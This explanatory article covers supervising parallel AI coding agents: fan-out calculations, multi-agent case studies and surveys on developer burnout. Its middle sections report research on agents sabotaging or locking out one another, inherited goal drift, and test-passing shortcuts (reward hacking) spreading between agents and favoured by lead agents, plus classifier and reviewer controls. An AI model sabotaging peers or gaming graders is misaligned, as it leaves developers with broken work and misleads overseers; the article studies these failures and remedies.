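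Agents did better on a task that was easy to divide. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, discussed their findings on a forum and submitted them to a separate agent for a final decision. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals aren't directly comparable because about half of the group's flaws were in code outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a team with the budget could use both.

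Independent agents can also interfere with each other's work if nobody tells them about one another. Anthropic gave three agents the same running program and told each to convert it to a different language. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either never settled or ended with one agent locking out the others. A developer is unlikely to give such contradictory orders deliberately, but two developers at the same firm could do it by accident. Separate copies of the code with limited permissions would keep the damage small.

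### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on supervising robots has a simple formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich called the number of robots that one person can keep busy the fan-out. For coding agents it is

N = (A + B) ÷ B

where A is the time an agent works alone and B is the attention it then needs. If an agent works for 25 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of answering, reviewing and merging, its full cycle takes 35 minutes. The developer can fit 3.5 ten-minute visits into that cycle, so

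N = (25 + 10) ÷ 10 = 3.5

Three agents would leave the developer a little spare time, and a fourth would sometimes have to wait.

Longer runs let a developer supervise more agents at once only if the attention each run needs grows more slowly than its length. If an agent works alone for 50 minutes instead of 25, but its output takes 20 minutes to review instead of 10, N = (50 + 20) ÷ 20, which is still 3.5. If the 50-minute result took 10 minutes to check, the limit would rise to 6. With 25-minute runs and the 20-minute average review from the earlier example, it would be 2.25.

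A developer can also raise the limit by checking less. Someone who approves each result after two minutes can run 13.5 agents by this formula. The number of agents a person runs is therefore a poor measure of their skill at running them.

The formula omits the time it takes to switch between tasks. A developer who turns from the login bug to the tax report has to remember what the tax report was for, what the agent had already tried and which questions remain open. If that takes three minutes, each visit lasts 13 minutes and the limit falls to (25 + 13) ÷ 13 ≈ 2.9. The formula also omits conflicts between branches, which increase with the number of agents. If each other running agent adds a minute of merging work to every visit, the limit is about 3.1 instead of 3.5. Finally, the formula assumes that the developer works as quickly in the tenth hour of supervision as in the first, although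 constant switching is tiring.

The formula ignores uneven timing, which causes delays here as it does in a review queue. The table shows the results when run times and visit times vary randomly around the same averages of 25 and 10 minutes, following the same exponential distribution as before.

| Agents | Tasks finished per hour, perfect timing | Tasks finished per hour, random timing | Average wait before the developer looks |
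|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | none |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 27 minutes |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 45 minutes |

Each task needs ten minutes of the developer's attention, so the developer can finish at most six an hour. Going from four agents to eight adds less than one task an hour and almost quadruples the wait. These figures leave out switching and conflicts, which would make the larger fleets look worse.

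### A compiler built by 16 agents

Some projects have used far more agents than one person could supervise in this way. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler in two weeks. They used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor.

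The project had no lead agent. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and forced the second agent to choose again. After finishing the work, an agent merged in the others' changes, sent its own to the shared repository and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. A new session then started immediately with an empty context, so the agents had to keep notes on progress and failed attempts for later sessions.

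Carlini put most of the human effort into tests instead of supervising each agent, because an agent working alone solves whatever problem the tests define. The test program printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file, to keep the agents' contexts small. It could also run a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when its own change had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

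Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the group was no faster than a single agent. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in the remainder, and different agents could look for faults in different files. When a whole export fails, the developer of the invoicing application could similarly replace all but one part of it with known correct results.

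Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests of every change, but the problem returned whenever the agents tackled the remaining limitations. The finished compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off, and it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. However, SpecBench later showed that the compiler accepted many invalid programs, which the tests had never covered. Sixteen agents can all miss the same fault if they all work towards the same tests.

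### A proof written by 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team with a lead. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. In a November experiment, 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. They used about a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

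One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead split the problem into parts and assigned them, and the helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Earlier attempts had failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so each of the 1,000 agents had its own small virtual machine.

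Anthropic also limited what the agents could do. The machines had no internet access, a classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

The comparison with September favors the larger team because it had a newer model and started with 47 results that the earlier project had already proved. Even so, the larger team was only about nine times as fast with perhaps 20 or 30 times as many agents.

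Checking was also far easier than it is for ordinary software. The agents wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody had to read a proof to know it was valid. A person only had to make sure the agents were proving the right 60 statements. In the fan-out formula, the attention each agent needed was close to zero. The invoicing developer has no program that can check whether an export is what the accountant wanted.

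### Faults that no agent owns

Splitting work among agents can leave nobody responsible for the whole. One agent might make the export round each line of an invoice, while another makes the tax report round only the total. Each agent does its own task correctly, but their totals differ by a few cents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how teams handle such gaps by comparing a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules, and the programmers couldn't message one another. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

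No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, for an average of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents had to decide which goal to favour, and their instructions said that a missed case was fatal. The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

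The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how its team did on another task.

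Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The agents may never run the assembled program on real data, so none of them sees that it sends sick patients home, or one may see this but do nothing because the fault is in another agent's module. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the recommender task, and the 16% could be due to chance.

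The researchers point out that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every judgement with a quotation. The remedies provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them.

Teams can also fail to use what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to identify the right one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In a coding project, the agent that notices the rounding difference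 has to mention it, and the others have to take it seriously.

### Faults that spread from one agent to the next

An agent that takes over a task may also take on the previous agent's drift from its goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a stock-trading simulation. The agent was instructed to maximise profit but received messages and news pressing it to favour low emissions instead. They measured drift as the share of money in the wrong kind of stock, so a portfolio with 30% in low-emission stocks scored 0.3.

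Newer models that started the task themselves showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the history of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. In a harder version, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the wrong stocks they had inherited.

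An agent that follows the project's rules in its own code but leaves its predecessor's violations in place would be making a similar mistake. The experiment involved no programming, each condition had only ten runs, and all the models have since been replaced. A second simulation, of an emergency room, also suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, there is little reason to give a new agent the full transcript of a failed session when the current code and a clean description of the task would be enough.

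Test shortcuts can spread between agents through the code they share. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (September 2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained small open models on hard contest problems with an easily fooled grader until the models learned to fool it. Other agents, acting as their teammates, then received several of these models' accepted solutions to different problems as references and wrote their own code for a new problem. The researchers counted a shortcut only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one.

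In another arrangement, the teammate wrote a plan, and a second agent turned it into code and could revise it after feedback. The table gives results for two of the trained teammates.

| Agent | Submissions with a shortcut after seeing five solutions by the Qwen teammate | The same, Gemma teammate | Problems with a shortcut when following the Qwen teammate's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
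| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40.9% |

The two teammates used different tricks, and the Qwen model's looked more like ordinary project code, which probably made it easier to copy. Llama never copied the trick from examples but often followed a plan that called for it. Plans from an untrained teammate led to almost no shortcuts. After seeing ten of the Qwen model's solutions, GPT-5.5 took a shortcut in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again with the test results, although it appears unaffected in the second column.

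Whether a shortcut spreads or dies out depends on how much honest code surrounds it. Suppose a small share x of the accepted solutions in a project contain one, and each new agent looks at k solutions. The chance that it sees a shortcut is about kx. If seeing one leads it to copy the trick with probability θ, and agents otherwise solve the task honestly with probability u, the share in the next round is roughly x multiplied by

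R = kθ ÷ u

With k = 5, θ = 0.06 and u = 0.6, R is 0.5 and the share halves each round. On harder tasks, where u is 0.2, R is 1.5 and the share grows. Hu and colleagues saw both patterns. Honest solutions diluted the shortcuts across the full set of problems, but on hard problems the shortcuts often persisted after the original teammate had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shortcuts became more common and the code comments defending them became more persuasive.

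A coordinating agent can make cheating worse even when it doesn't cheat. When several lead agents chose which of four programming agents should get each task, they picked a model trained to cheat more often than an honest version of the same model, because the cheating model's record of passed tests looked better.

The rates in the table are much higher than developers should expect in a normal project, because the teammates had learned to cheat and the grader was weak. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted one approved test shortcut in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. None of the runs copied the shortcut. If the true rate had been above about 1.5%, at least one probably would have. Mawer set up the test in response to a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, and argues that the danger comes from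 a team accepting cheating rather than from shortcuts in its code. But none of the 200 runs removed the shortcut either, so it stayed in the code with no one responsible for fixing it.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of organising their teams. The table shows how many points each way added to the team's safety score, averaged over the five models. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases the team caught. In the second, it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

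| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5, not significant | +4.3 |
| Published safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5, not significant |
| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Having a lead seems to make it more likely that someone runs the assembled program and fixes what is wrong. The specification seems to have little effect on testing but to lead the programmers to make more cautious choices. Only the combination worked fairly reliably, and on the recommender it still did worse than a single agent. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' agents may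 respond differently.

In the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap. Having them review one another's modules didn't either, even with instructions to consider the whole system.

Hu and colleagues had much more success with reviewers. When agents reviewed their own code, every model tested delivered fewer shortcuts, though most still delivered some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most shortcuts, and several let through almost none. The two studies' results probably differ because the researchers looked for different faults. A reviewer can see a test shortcut in the code it is reading, but a program that sends sick patients home may consist of eight modules that each look fine.

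The reviewing agents also rejected some honest solutions, and most of them accepted more shortcuts when they could see that the code had passed its tests. The invoicing firm could therefore have a separate agent read each pull request without the test results, and make another responsible for running the full export after every merge. If both agents run the same model, they may overlook the same things. In one of Anthropic's groups, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch the same name.

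Limiting unfinished work reduces waiting and merge conflicts with little loss of output. In the earlier table, a developer with eight agents finishes hardly more than a developer with four, and each result waits 45 minutes instead of 12. With eight agents, about seven other changes are merged on average between the start of a task and its own merge, compared with about three with four agents, so conflicts are more likely. The invoicing developer could run three agents and start a new task only after merging or discarding one of their results. If the export needs a second round of corrections, the login agent then sits idle for a while, which is much less of a problem than another unread pull request.

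## Why developers report exhaustion

The invoicing developer's three agents together finish about four tasks an hour, so in an eight-hour day the developer has to judge more than 30 results, each in a different part of the code. Most people would be tired after that, but that doesn't mean the developer is burning out. Much of the reporting on AI and exhaustion treats tiredness and burnout as the same thing.

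### Burnout, fatigue and "brain fry"

The World Health Organization defines burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic, badly managed stress at work. It has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy (feeling less able to do the job well). A developer who is worn out at the end of the week but looks forward to returning to work has at most the first dimension.

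Decision fatigue is narrower. Help Net Security describes it as having fewer mental resources left to make the next choice well after making many. By the thirtieth result of the day, the invoicing developer may approve an export without opening the file.

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, introduced the newer term "AI brain fry" in BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). According to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*, they define it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or a kind of hangover. Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, told Rumage (2026), in *AI Is Frying Developers' Brains. Here Are Some Ways to Fix It*, that people can usually sleep off brain fry but not burnout.

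BCG's results suggest that burnout and mental fatigue are distinct. Workers who used AI to replace tedious tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, but their mental fatigue scores were no lower. AI could therefore make a job more enjoyable and still leave people mentally foggy in the evening. Brain fry might lead to burnout if it recurs often enough, but Kellerman said nobody has yet demonstrated this.

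### What the surveys measured

In *From Gains to Strains* (2025), Feng, Afroz and Sarma studied burnout among developers. They recruited 442 people, mostly developers, through 56 open-source communities and professional groups, and published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026. Participants rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements covered having a manageable workload, feeling exhausted, losing interest and having job security. The job security statement is a poor match for the WHO's third dimension of burnout, reduced professional efficacy, because a capable developer at a company planning layoffs can feel insecure without feeling ineffective.

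Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,463 developers between July and September and found that 62% had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, the same as the year before. This doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because a question about a whole career doesn't count repeat burnouts. First burnouts would also have changed the figure only slightly. If one in ten of the developers who had never burned out had done so that year, it would have risen by less than four points.

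The same survey asked about recent experiences, and three of the answers roughly match the WHO's dimensions.

| Dimension | What respondents had recently experienced | Share of those who answered | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Feeling emotionally drained after work | 57% | 47% |
| Cynicism | Growing cynicism about their work or industry | 60% | 49% |
| Reduced efficacy | Feeling less effective at work | 45% | 37% |

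Every listed option was a complaint, so people with nothing to complain about probably skipped the question. The last column counts everyone who skipped it as having no complaint, so the true shares probably lie between the two columns. The figures don't show how many people had all three problems. Devographics first asked the question in 2026, so the figures also don't show whether the problems have become more common.

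The clearest sign of an increase comes from a yearly survey, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), in which the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7%. The respondents included designers, researchers and founders as well as developers, and part of the change could come from different people answering the second time.

Other surveys asked only about happiness. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 33% of 18,876 respondents were not happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 22% were happy. It reports fewer happy people and more unhappy ones than the year before. The 33% is not a burnout rate, because the unhappy group could include developers who are bored and have too little to do.

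### Constant checking and switching

Search Engine Journal reports that BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January 2026. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced this kind of fatigue at some point, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). A single episode would be enough to answer yes, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers regularly feel this way.

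The rate of brain fry was 18% in software engineering and development and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro. The survey covered many industries, and if its software group had 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around 18% would run from roughly 10% to 26%. Developers may well be no more prone to brain fry than other people who use AI.

Overseeing AI was the most draining part of the work. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that high oversight went with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Kellerman attributes this to reviewers having to reconstruct what an agent was trying to do before they can tell whether its work is correct. The agent also presents everything with the same confidence, and reviewers can start to doubt their own judgement.

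Developers describe something similar. One participant in the study by Feng and colleagues called every piece of inserted code a small peer review that interrupted their thinking. Another spent more time reviewing an AI-written document than its author spent producing it. A senior engineering manager in BCG's study, quoted in Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked*, kept switching between one tool for technical decisions and another for drafts, double-checking everything, and felt mentally crowded rather than physically tired. Rumage reports that the programmer Simon Willison finds managing four agents exhausting and often feels wiped out by 11 a.m.

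Many developers trust AI only when they can check its output, so checking is hard to avoid. In Stack Overflow's survey, 48% said they trusted the output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

BCG also found that people with brain fry reported more decision fatigue and more mistakes, including 39% more major ones. Of this group, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others. These findings are self-reported, and someone who feels foggy may notice more mistakes. Jobs that need close oversight of AI may also have been more demanding to begin with. Checking and switching convincingly explain fatigue at the end of the day, but the evidence that they cause burnout is much weaker.

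### Work that expands

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. Willison (2026) says the study ran from April to December 2025. Ye regularly watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across departments. The company let its staff use AI but didn't require it.

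In an interview with Counts, a writer at the university's business school, Ye described how the work expanded. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day had fewer natural breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, sometimes with multiple agents running in the background.

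The invoicing developer could easily do the same. An agent makes it easy to start the sales dashboard that nobody had time for, and sending a prompt from the sofa at nine takes only a minute. But the developer then has to fit the result into the next day's reviews. Ye warns that the extra output can become the new standard, which pressures people to expand their work again.

Ye and Ranganathan's study is good evidence that work can expand without an order from management. But it covered one company without a comparison group, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere, and it didn't measure burnout. Perhaps its most useful detail is that people described momentum and new abilities while prompting, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A survey limited to whether people enjoy using AI would miss that strain.

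Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells tools for tracking engineering work, followed more than 500 developers as their employers introduced AI. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their usual hours. The increase in out-of-hours commits does not necessarily mean that developers worked longer days. Chen and Stratton found that firms' total commits rose by about 20% after they adopted agents. A developer who goes from 100 commits a month, 10 of them in the evening, to 120, 12 of them in the evening, also makes 20% more out-of-hours commits but could be working the same hours.

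Measured against output, evening work even fell slightly. Out-of-hours commits per merged pull request changed by a factor of

1.196 ÷ 1.272 ≈ 0.94

which is a drop of about 6%. An agent can also make a commit at midnight while its user is asleep. On the other hand, an hour spent reading code in the evening leaves no commit at all, so the count could also understate the extra work.

Multitudes' interviews provide some evidence of longer hours. Its founder, Lauren Peate, said people felt more pressure to get work done and seemed to be working more as a result, although the data don't prove that AI caused the increase. Tech workers in general seem to fear overwork more than replacement. In the survey by Segal and Rachitsky, 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay and 46% about getting stuck at an unsustainable pace, while 22% worried about losing their job to AI.

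### Difficulty stopping

Some developers say they work too much because they can't make themselves stop. Steve Yegge, who built Gas Town, a program for coordinating coding agents, wrote in June 2025 that each success brings a rush of dopamine and each failure a rush of adrenaline. Both come often and unpredictably, as they do for a gambler at a slot machine. Yegge was describing how the work felt and had no measurements, but unpredictable rewards are a plausible reason to send one more prompt. Rumage, who collected this and several similar accounts, adds that Yegge suddenly falls asleep at all hours after long sessions.

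Quentin Rousseau, the technical head of the software company Rootly, couldn't sleep properly for months after starting to use agents. New prompts and ideas for improving the code kept coming to him at night, and he eventually saw a doctor. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he slept four hours a night because he wanted to manage 10 agents working on three projects.

Francesco Bonacci, who founded a company that makes agent technology, had trouble finishing projects. While one agent worked, Bonacci would start another project, and by evening there were four half-finished ones. Bonacci also planned the same feature three times in one day, because planning felt more comfortable than committing to a plan. This looks more like decision fatigue than compulsion, so even in these few accounts, people aren't all describing the same condition.

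These people may be unusual. Several of them run companies or sell agent tools, they set their own hours, and they wrote about their experiences because those were striking. An employee with a fixed finishing time may never feel this way. In the Devographics survey, 33% of those who answered the question about recent experiences had trouble disconnecting from work and 36% had trouble sleeping. But the survey had no question about whether AI was the reason, and caring for small children or being on call at night can cause the same problems.

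Developers' accounts suggest a cause of exhaustion that a lighter workload might not fix. If a developer keeps going because the next prompt might solve the problem, and a manager takes away some of their tasks, they may spend the freed time prompting the agent on another project.

### Loss of the craft

Many people became programmers because they like to build things themselves. *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists* (Bilić Arar, 2026) reports on interviews and research by Annie Vella, an engineering leader who wrote a master's thesis about AI coding assistants. Vella found that 77% of engineers spent less time writing code, and nearly half worried that their core skills would come second to prompting. At one company, several engineers resigned at the same time. Some hoped the role would return to what it had been, while others left the industry.

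According to the article, the best engineers are burning out because their identity is changing, rather than because of their workload. But the article relies partly on a study by Feng and colleagues whose findings put more emphasis on workload. Workload contributed more to their measure of job demands than organisational pressure did, and higher job demands were associated with higher burnout. They did not measure professional identity, but one participant described getting through far more work with AI while losing their passion for it, which suggests that both explanations can apply to the same person.

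Segal and Rachitsky asked respondents how AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals, which gives a rough idea of how many people feel this loss. About 49% felt "amplified", meaning they could do more and better work. Another 14% felt less sure of where they stood, and 5% felt less essential or less valuable. Burnout rose steadily from the "amplified" group to the group that felt less valuable. However, feeling less valuable is close to reduced efficacy, which is part of burnout, so the two answers would tend to go together whatever effect AI had.

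Developers' worries about losing skills have some basis. In an Anthropic experiment described by Scientific American, engineers solved a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, with the widest gap on debugging questions, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. An engineer who feels less competent after months of delegating may therefore be right, at least about code they didn't write.

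A 2025 working paper from Harvard Business School found that AI led open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time managing projects and reviewing contributions. The data come from a time when AI mostly suggested lines of code, which may explain why the result differs from Vella's. A developer who dislikes coordinating with others could have enjoyed that change and still dislike supervising agents.

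### Whether AI is the cause

Feng and colleagues tested their explanation with a statistical model of all 442 responses. The model estimates how burnout varies with each factor when the others stay the same. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in burnout, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that factor.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
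|---|---|---|
| Job demands (workload and organisational pressure) | +0.40 | +0.31 to +0.48 |
| Job resources (autonomy and chances to learn AI) | −0.36 | −0.45 to −0.28 |
| Positive view of AI | −0.25 | −0.33 to −0.15 |

Together, these factors account for about 40% of the variation in burnout, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. The researchers also asked how much people used AI but left it out of the model, so they never tested whether heavier users were more burned out. Some of the workload statements, such as having to do more work than one can do well, would apply to any busy job.

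The measures of burnout and workload also overlap. One of the burnout statements is about whether the workload is manageable, which is nearly the same as what the workload statements cover. The two measures passed the usual statistical tests for being separate, but the overlap probably still makes the connection between them look stronger than it is. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at a single time can't establish cause. Developers who are already burned out may see every demand as heavier and like AI less.

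LeadDev's article nevertheless presents the result as proof that AI-related demands increase burnout. It also takes the lack of a significant link between burnout and role, seniority or company size as a sign that burnout is widespread. That doesn't follow, because juniors and seniors would also have similar scores if hardly anyone in either group were burned out.

Job insecurity is a serious alternative explanation for developers' exhaustion. In the Devographics survey, nearly one in ten developers had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months, and about a quarter thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Layoffs can leave the remaining developers with more work and more fear of losing their jobs, whether or not they use agents. One of the four statements Feng and colleagues used to measure burnout is about job security,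 so fear of layoffs would directly raise the burnout score.

Employers can also make AI exhausting by how they introduce it. Some participants in the same study had to use AI so that management could report a number, and one thought the tools were fine but had ruined leaders' expectations. Pressure can also increase AI use. LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026) reports that junior and intermediate developers in Multitudes' data used AI more during a stressful launch, while senior engineers largely stopped adopting it until the launch ended. A survey taken during that launch would have found tired juniors who used a lot of AI, although the deadline could have caused both.

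Many developers like working with AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of all respondents saw AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 71% of daily users. Some of the developers METR tried to recruit were unwilling to do half their tasks without it. This suggests that AI doesn't simply make the job miserable, but people who like AI choose to use it more, and those who hated the change may have left the profession before the survey. Refusing to work without a tool can also be a sign of dependence, which the programmer Armin Ronacher has described among heavy users of agents.

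Enthusiasm may protect against burnout but increase brain fry. BCG told Axios that it had seen brain fry in people regarded as high performers, and that those most at risk were early adopters who used several tools or oversaw several agents. Feng and colleagues found less burnout among people with a positive view of AI. An enthusiastic developer may start more agents and get more tired, but be less likely to become cynical about the work.

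None of these studies recorded how often an agent broke a standing instruction or took a test shortcut, so none of them links those failures directly to burnout or shows how much they might contribute compared with deadlines and layoffs. An indirect link is plausible, because failures create rework, rework adds to the workload, and a heavy workload is associated with burnout. Participants in the study by Feng and colleagues complained about tracking down subtle bugs and cleaning up after AI.

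Exhaustion could also make developers check code less carefully. A commentary published by O'Reilly argues that tired developers are tempted to accept code because it works and passes its tests, without considering how it fits into the whole system. They then understand less of their own system, which the researcher Margaret Storey calls cognitive debt, and every later change takes more effort. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous permission prompts, testers refused fewer prompts late in a session, which fits this argument, though the cause could be habit rather than fatigue.

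### Proposed limits and how well anyone has tested them

Most of the proposed remedies are sensible, but their support ranges from one person's experience to a correlation in a survey.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most four or five hours a day with agents | Yegge, in O'Reilly | Personal experience |
| No more than three AI tools | Readers of the BCG survey | Workers' own estimates of their productivity |
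| Planned pauses, batched updates and regular check-ins | Ye, in Counts | No test reported |
| Smaller changes and rotating reviewers | Feng and colleagues | No test reported |
| Managers who answer questions about AI | Rumage | Mental fatigue 15% lower in BCG's survey |
| More autonomy and training | Feng and colleagues | Lower burnout in their survey |

Yegge's limit of four hours a day would cut the invoicing developer's reviews from about 34 a day to 17. Running two agents instead of three for the full day would cut them only to about 26. The O'Reilly commentary points out that most developers spend at most a fifth of their time writing code, or about an hour and a half a day, so many would never reach the limit. But Stack Overflow found that nearly a third of daily users spend four hours or more a day with AI tools, so the limit would affect a large minority. It would help less if the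 employer still expected a full day's output, because the developer would have to review faster.

**Limits on parallel sessions.** In BCG's survey, people felt more productive with their second and third AI tools and less so with a fourth. Rumage calls these agents, but Search Engine Journal calls them tools. A developer running six Claude Code sessions is using one tool, while someone using a chatbot, a note-taker, an image generator and a search assistant is using four, so the result doesn't establish a limit of three sessions. The earlier fan-out calculation also gives a limit of about three, but it estimates how many agents a person has time for, not when that person gets tired.

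Rotating reviewers shares review work more fairly but doesn't reduce it. Smaller changes should make each review easier, and team habits do seem able to keep changes small. Conffab's *What We Learned Taking a Culture-First Approach to AI Adoption at scale* describes how pull requests stayed the same size or shrank at the software company Culture Amp, although they grew at other companies that adopted AI. But the research there, which covered about 200 engineers, also found more out-of-hours commits after AI adoption, so keeping pull requests small evidently doesn't always prevent out-of-hours work.

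Support from managers has the most evidence, though all of it is correlational. In BCG's survey, mental fatigue was 15% lower among workers whose managers took time to answer questions about AI, and 5% higher among those whose managers expected them to figure out AI on their own. Segal and Rachitsky found that the quality of a person's manager was the strongest driver of burnout. Good managers probably also set realistic deadlines and protect their teams from pointless targets, so answering questions about AI may be only a small part of what helps. Some companies rank developers by how many tokens they use. Ending that practice would remove one reason to run unnecessary agents.

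A larger company could easily test any of these limits. It could choose half its teams at random, limit them to three sessions or four hours for two months, and ask everyone the same questions about fatigue and burnout before and after. It should lower the limited teams' output targets to match, or the test would partly measure the effect of a tighter deadline. It should also count the instructions that agents broke and the shortcuts that reviewers found, to see whether the people with the worst agents were also the most exhausted. Two months is long enough to detect a change in daily fatigue but perhaps too short for burnout, which builds up more slowly.
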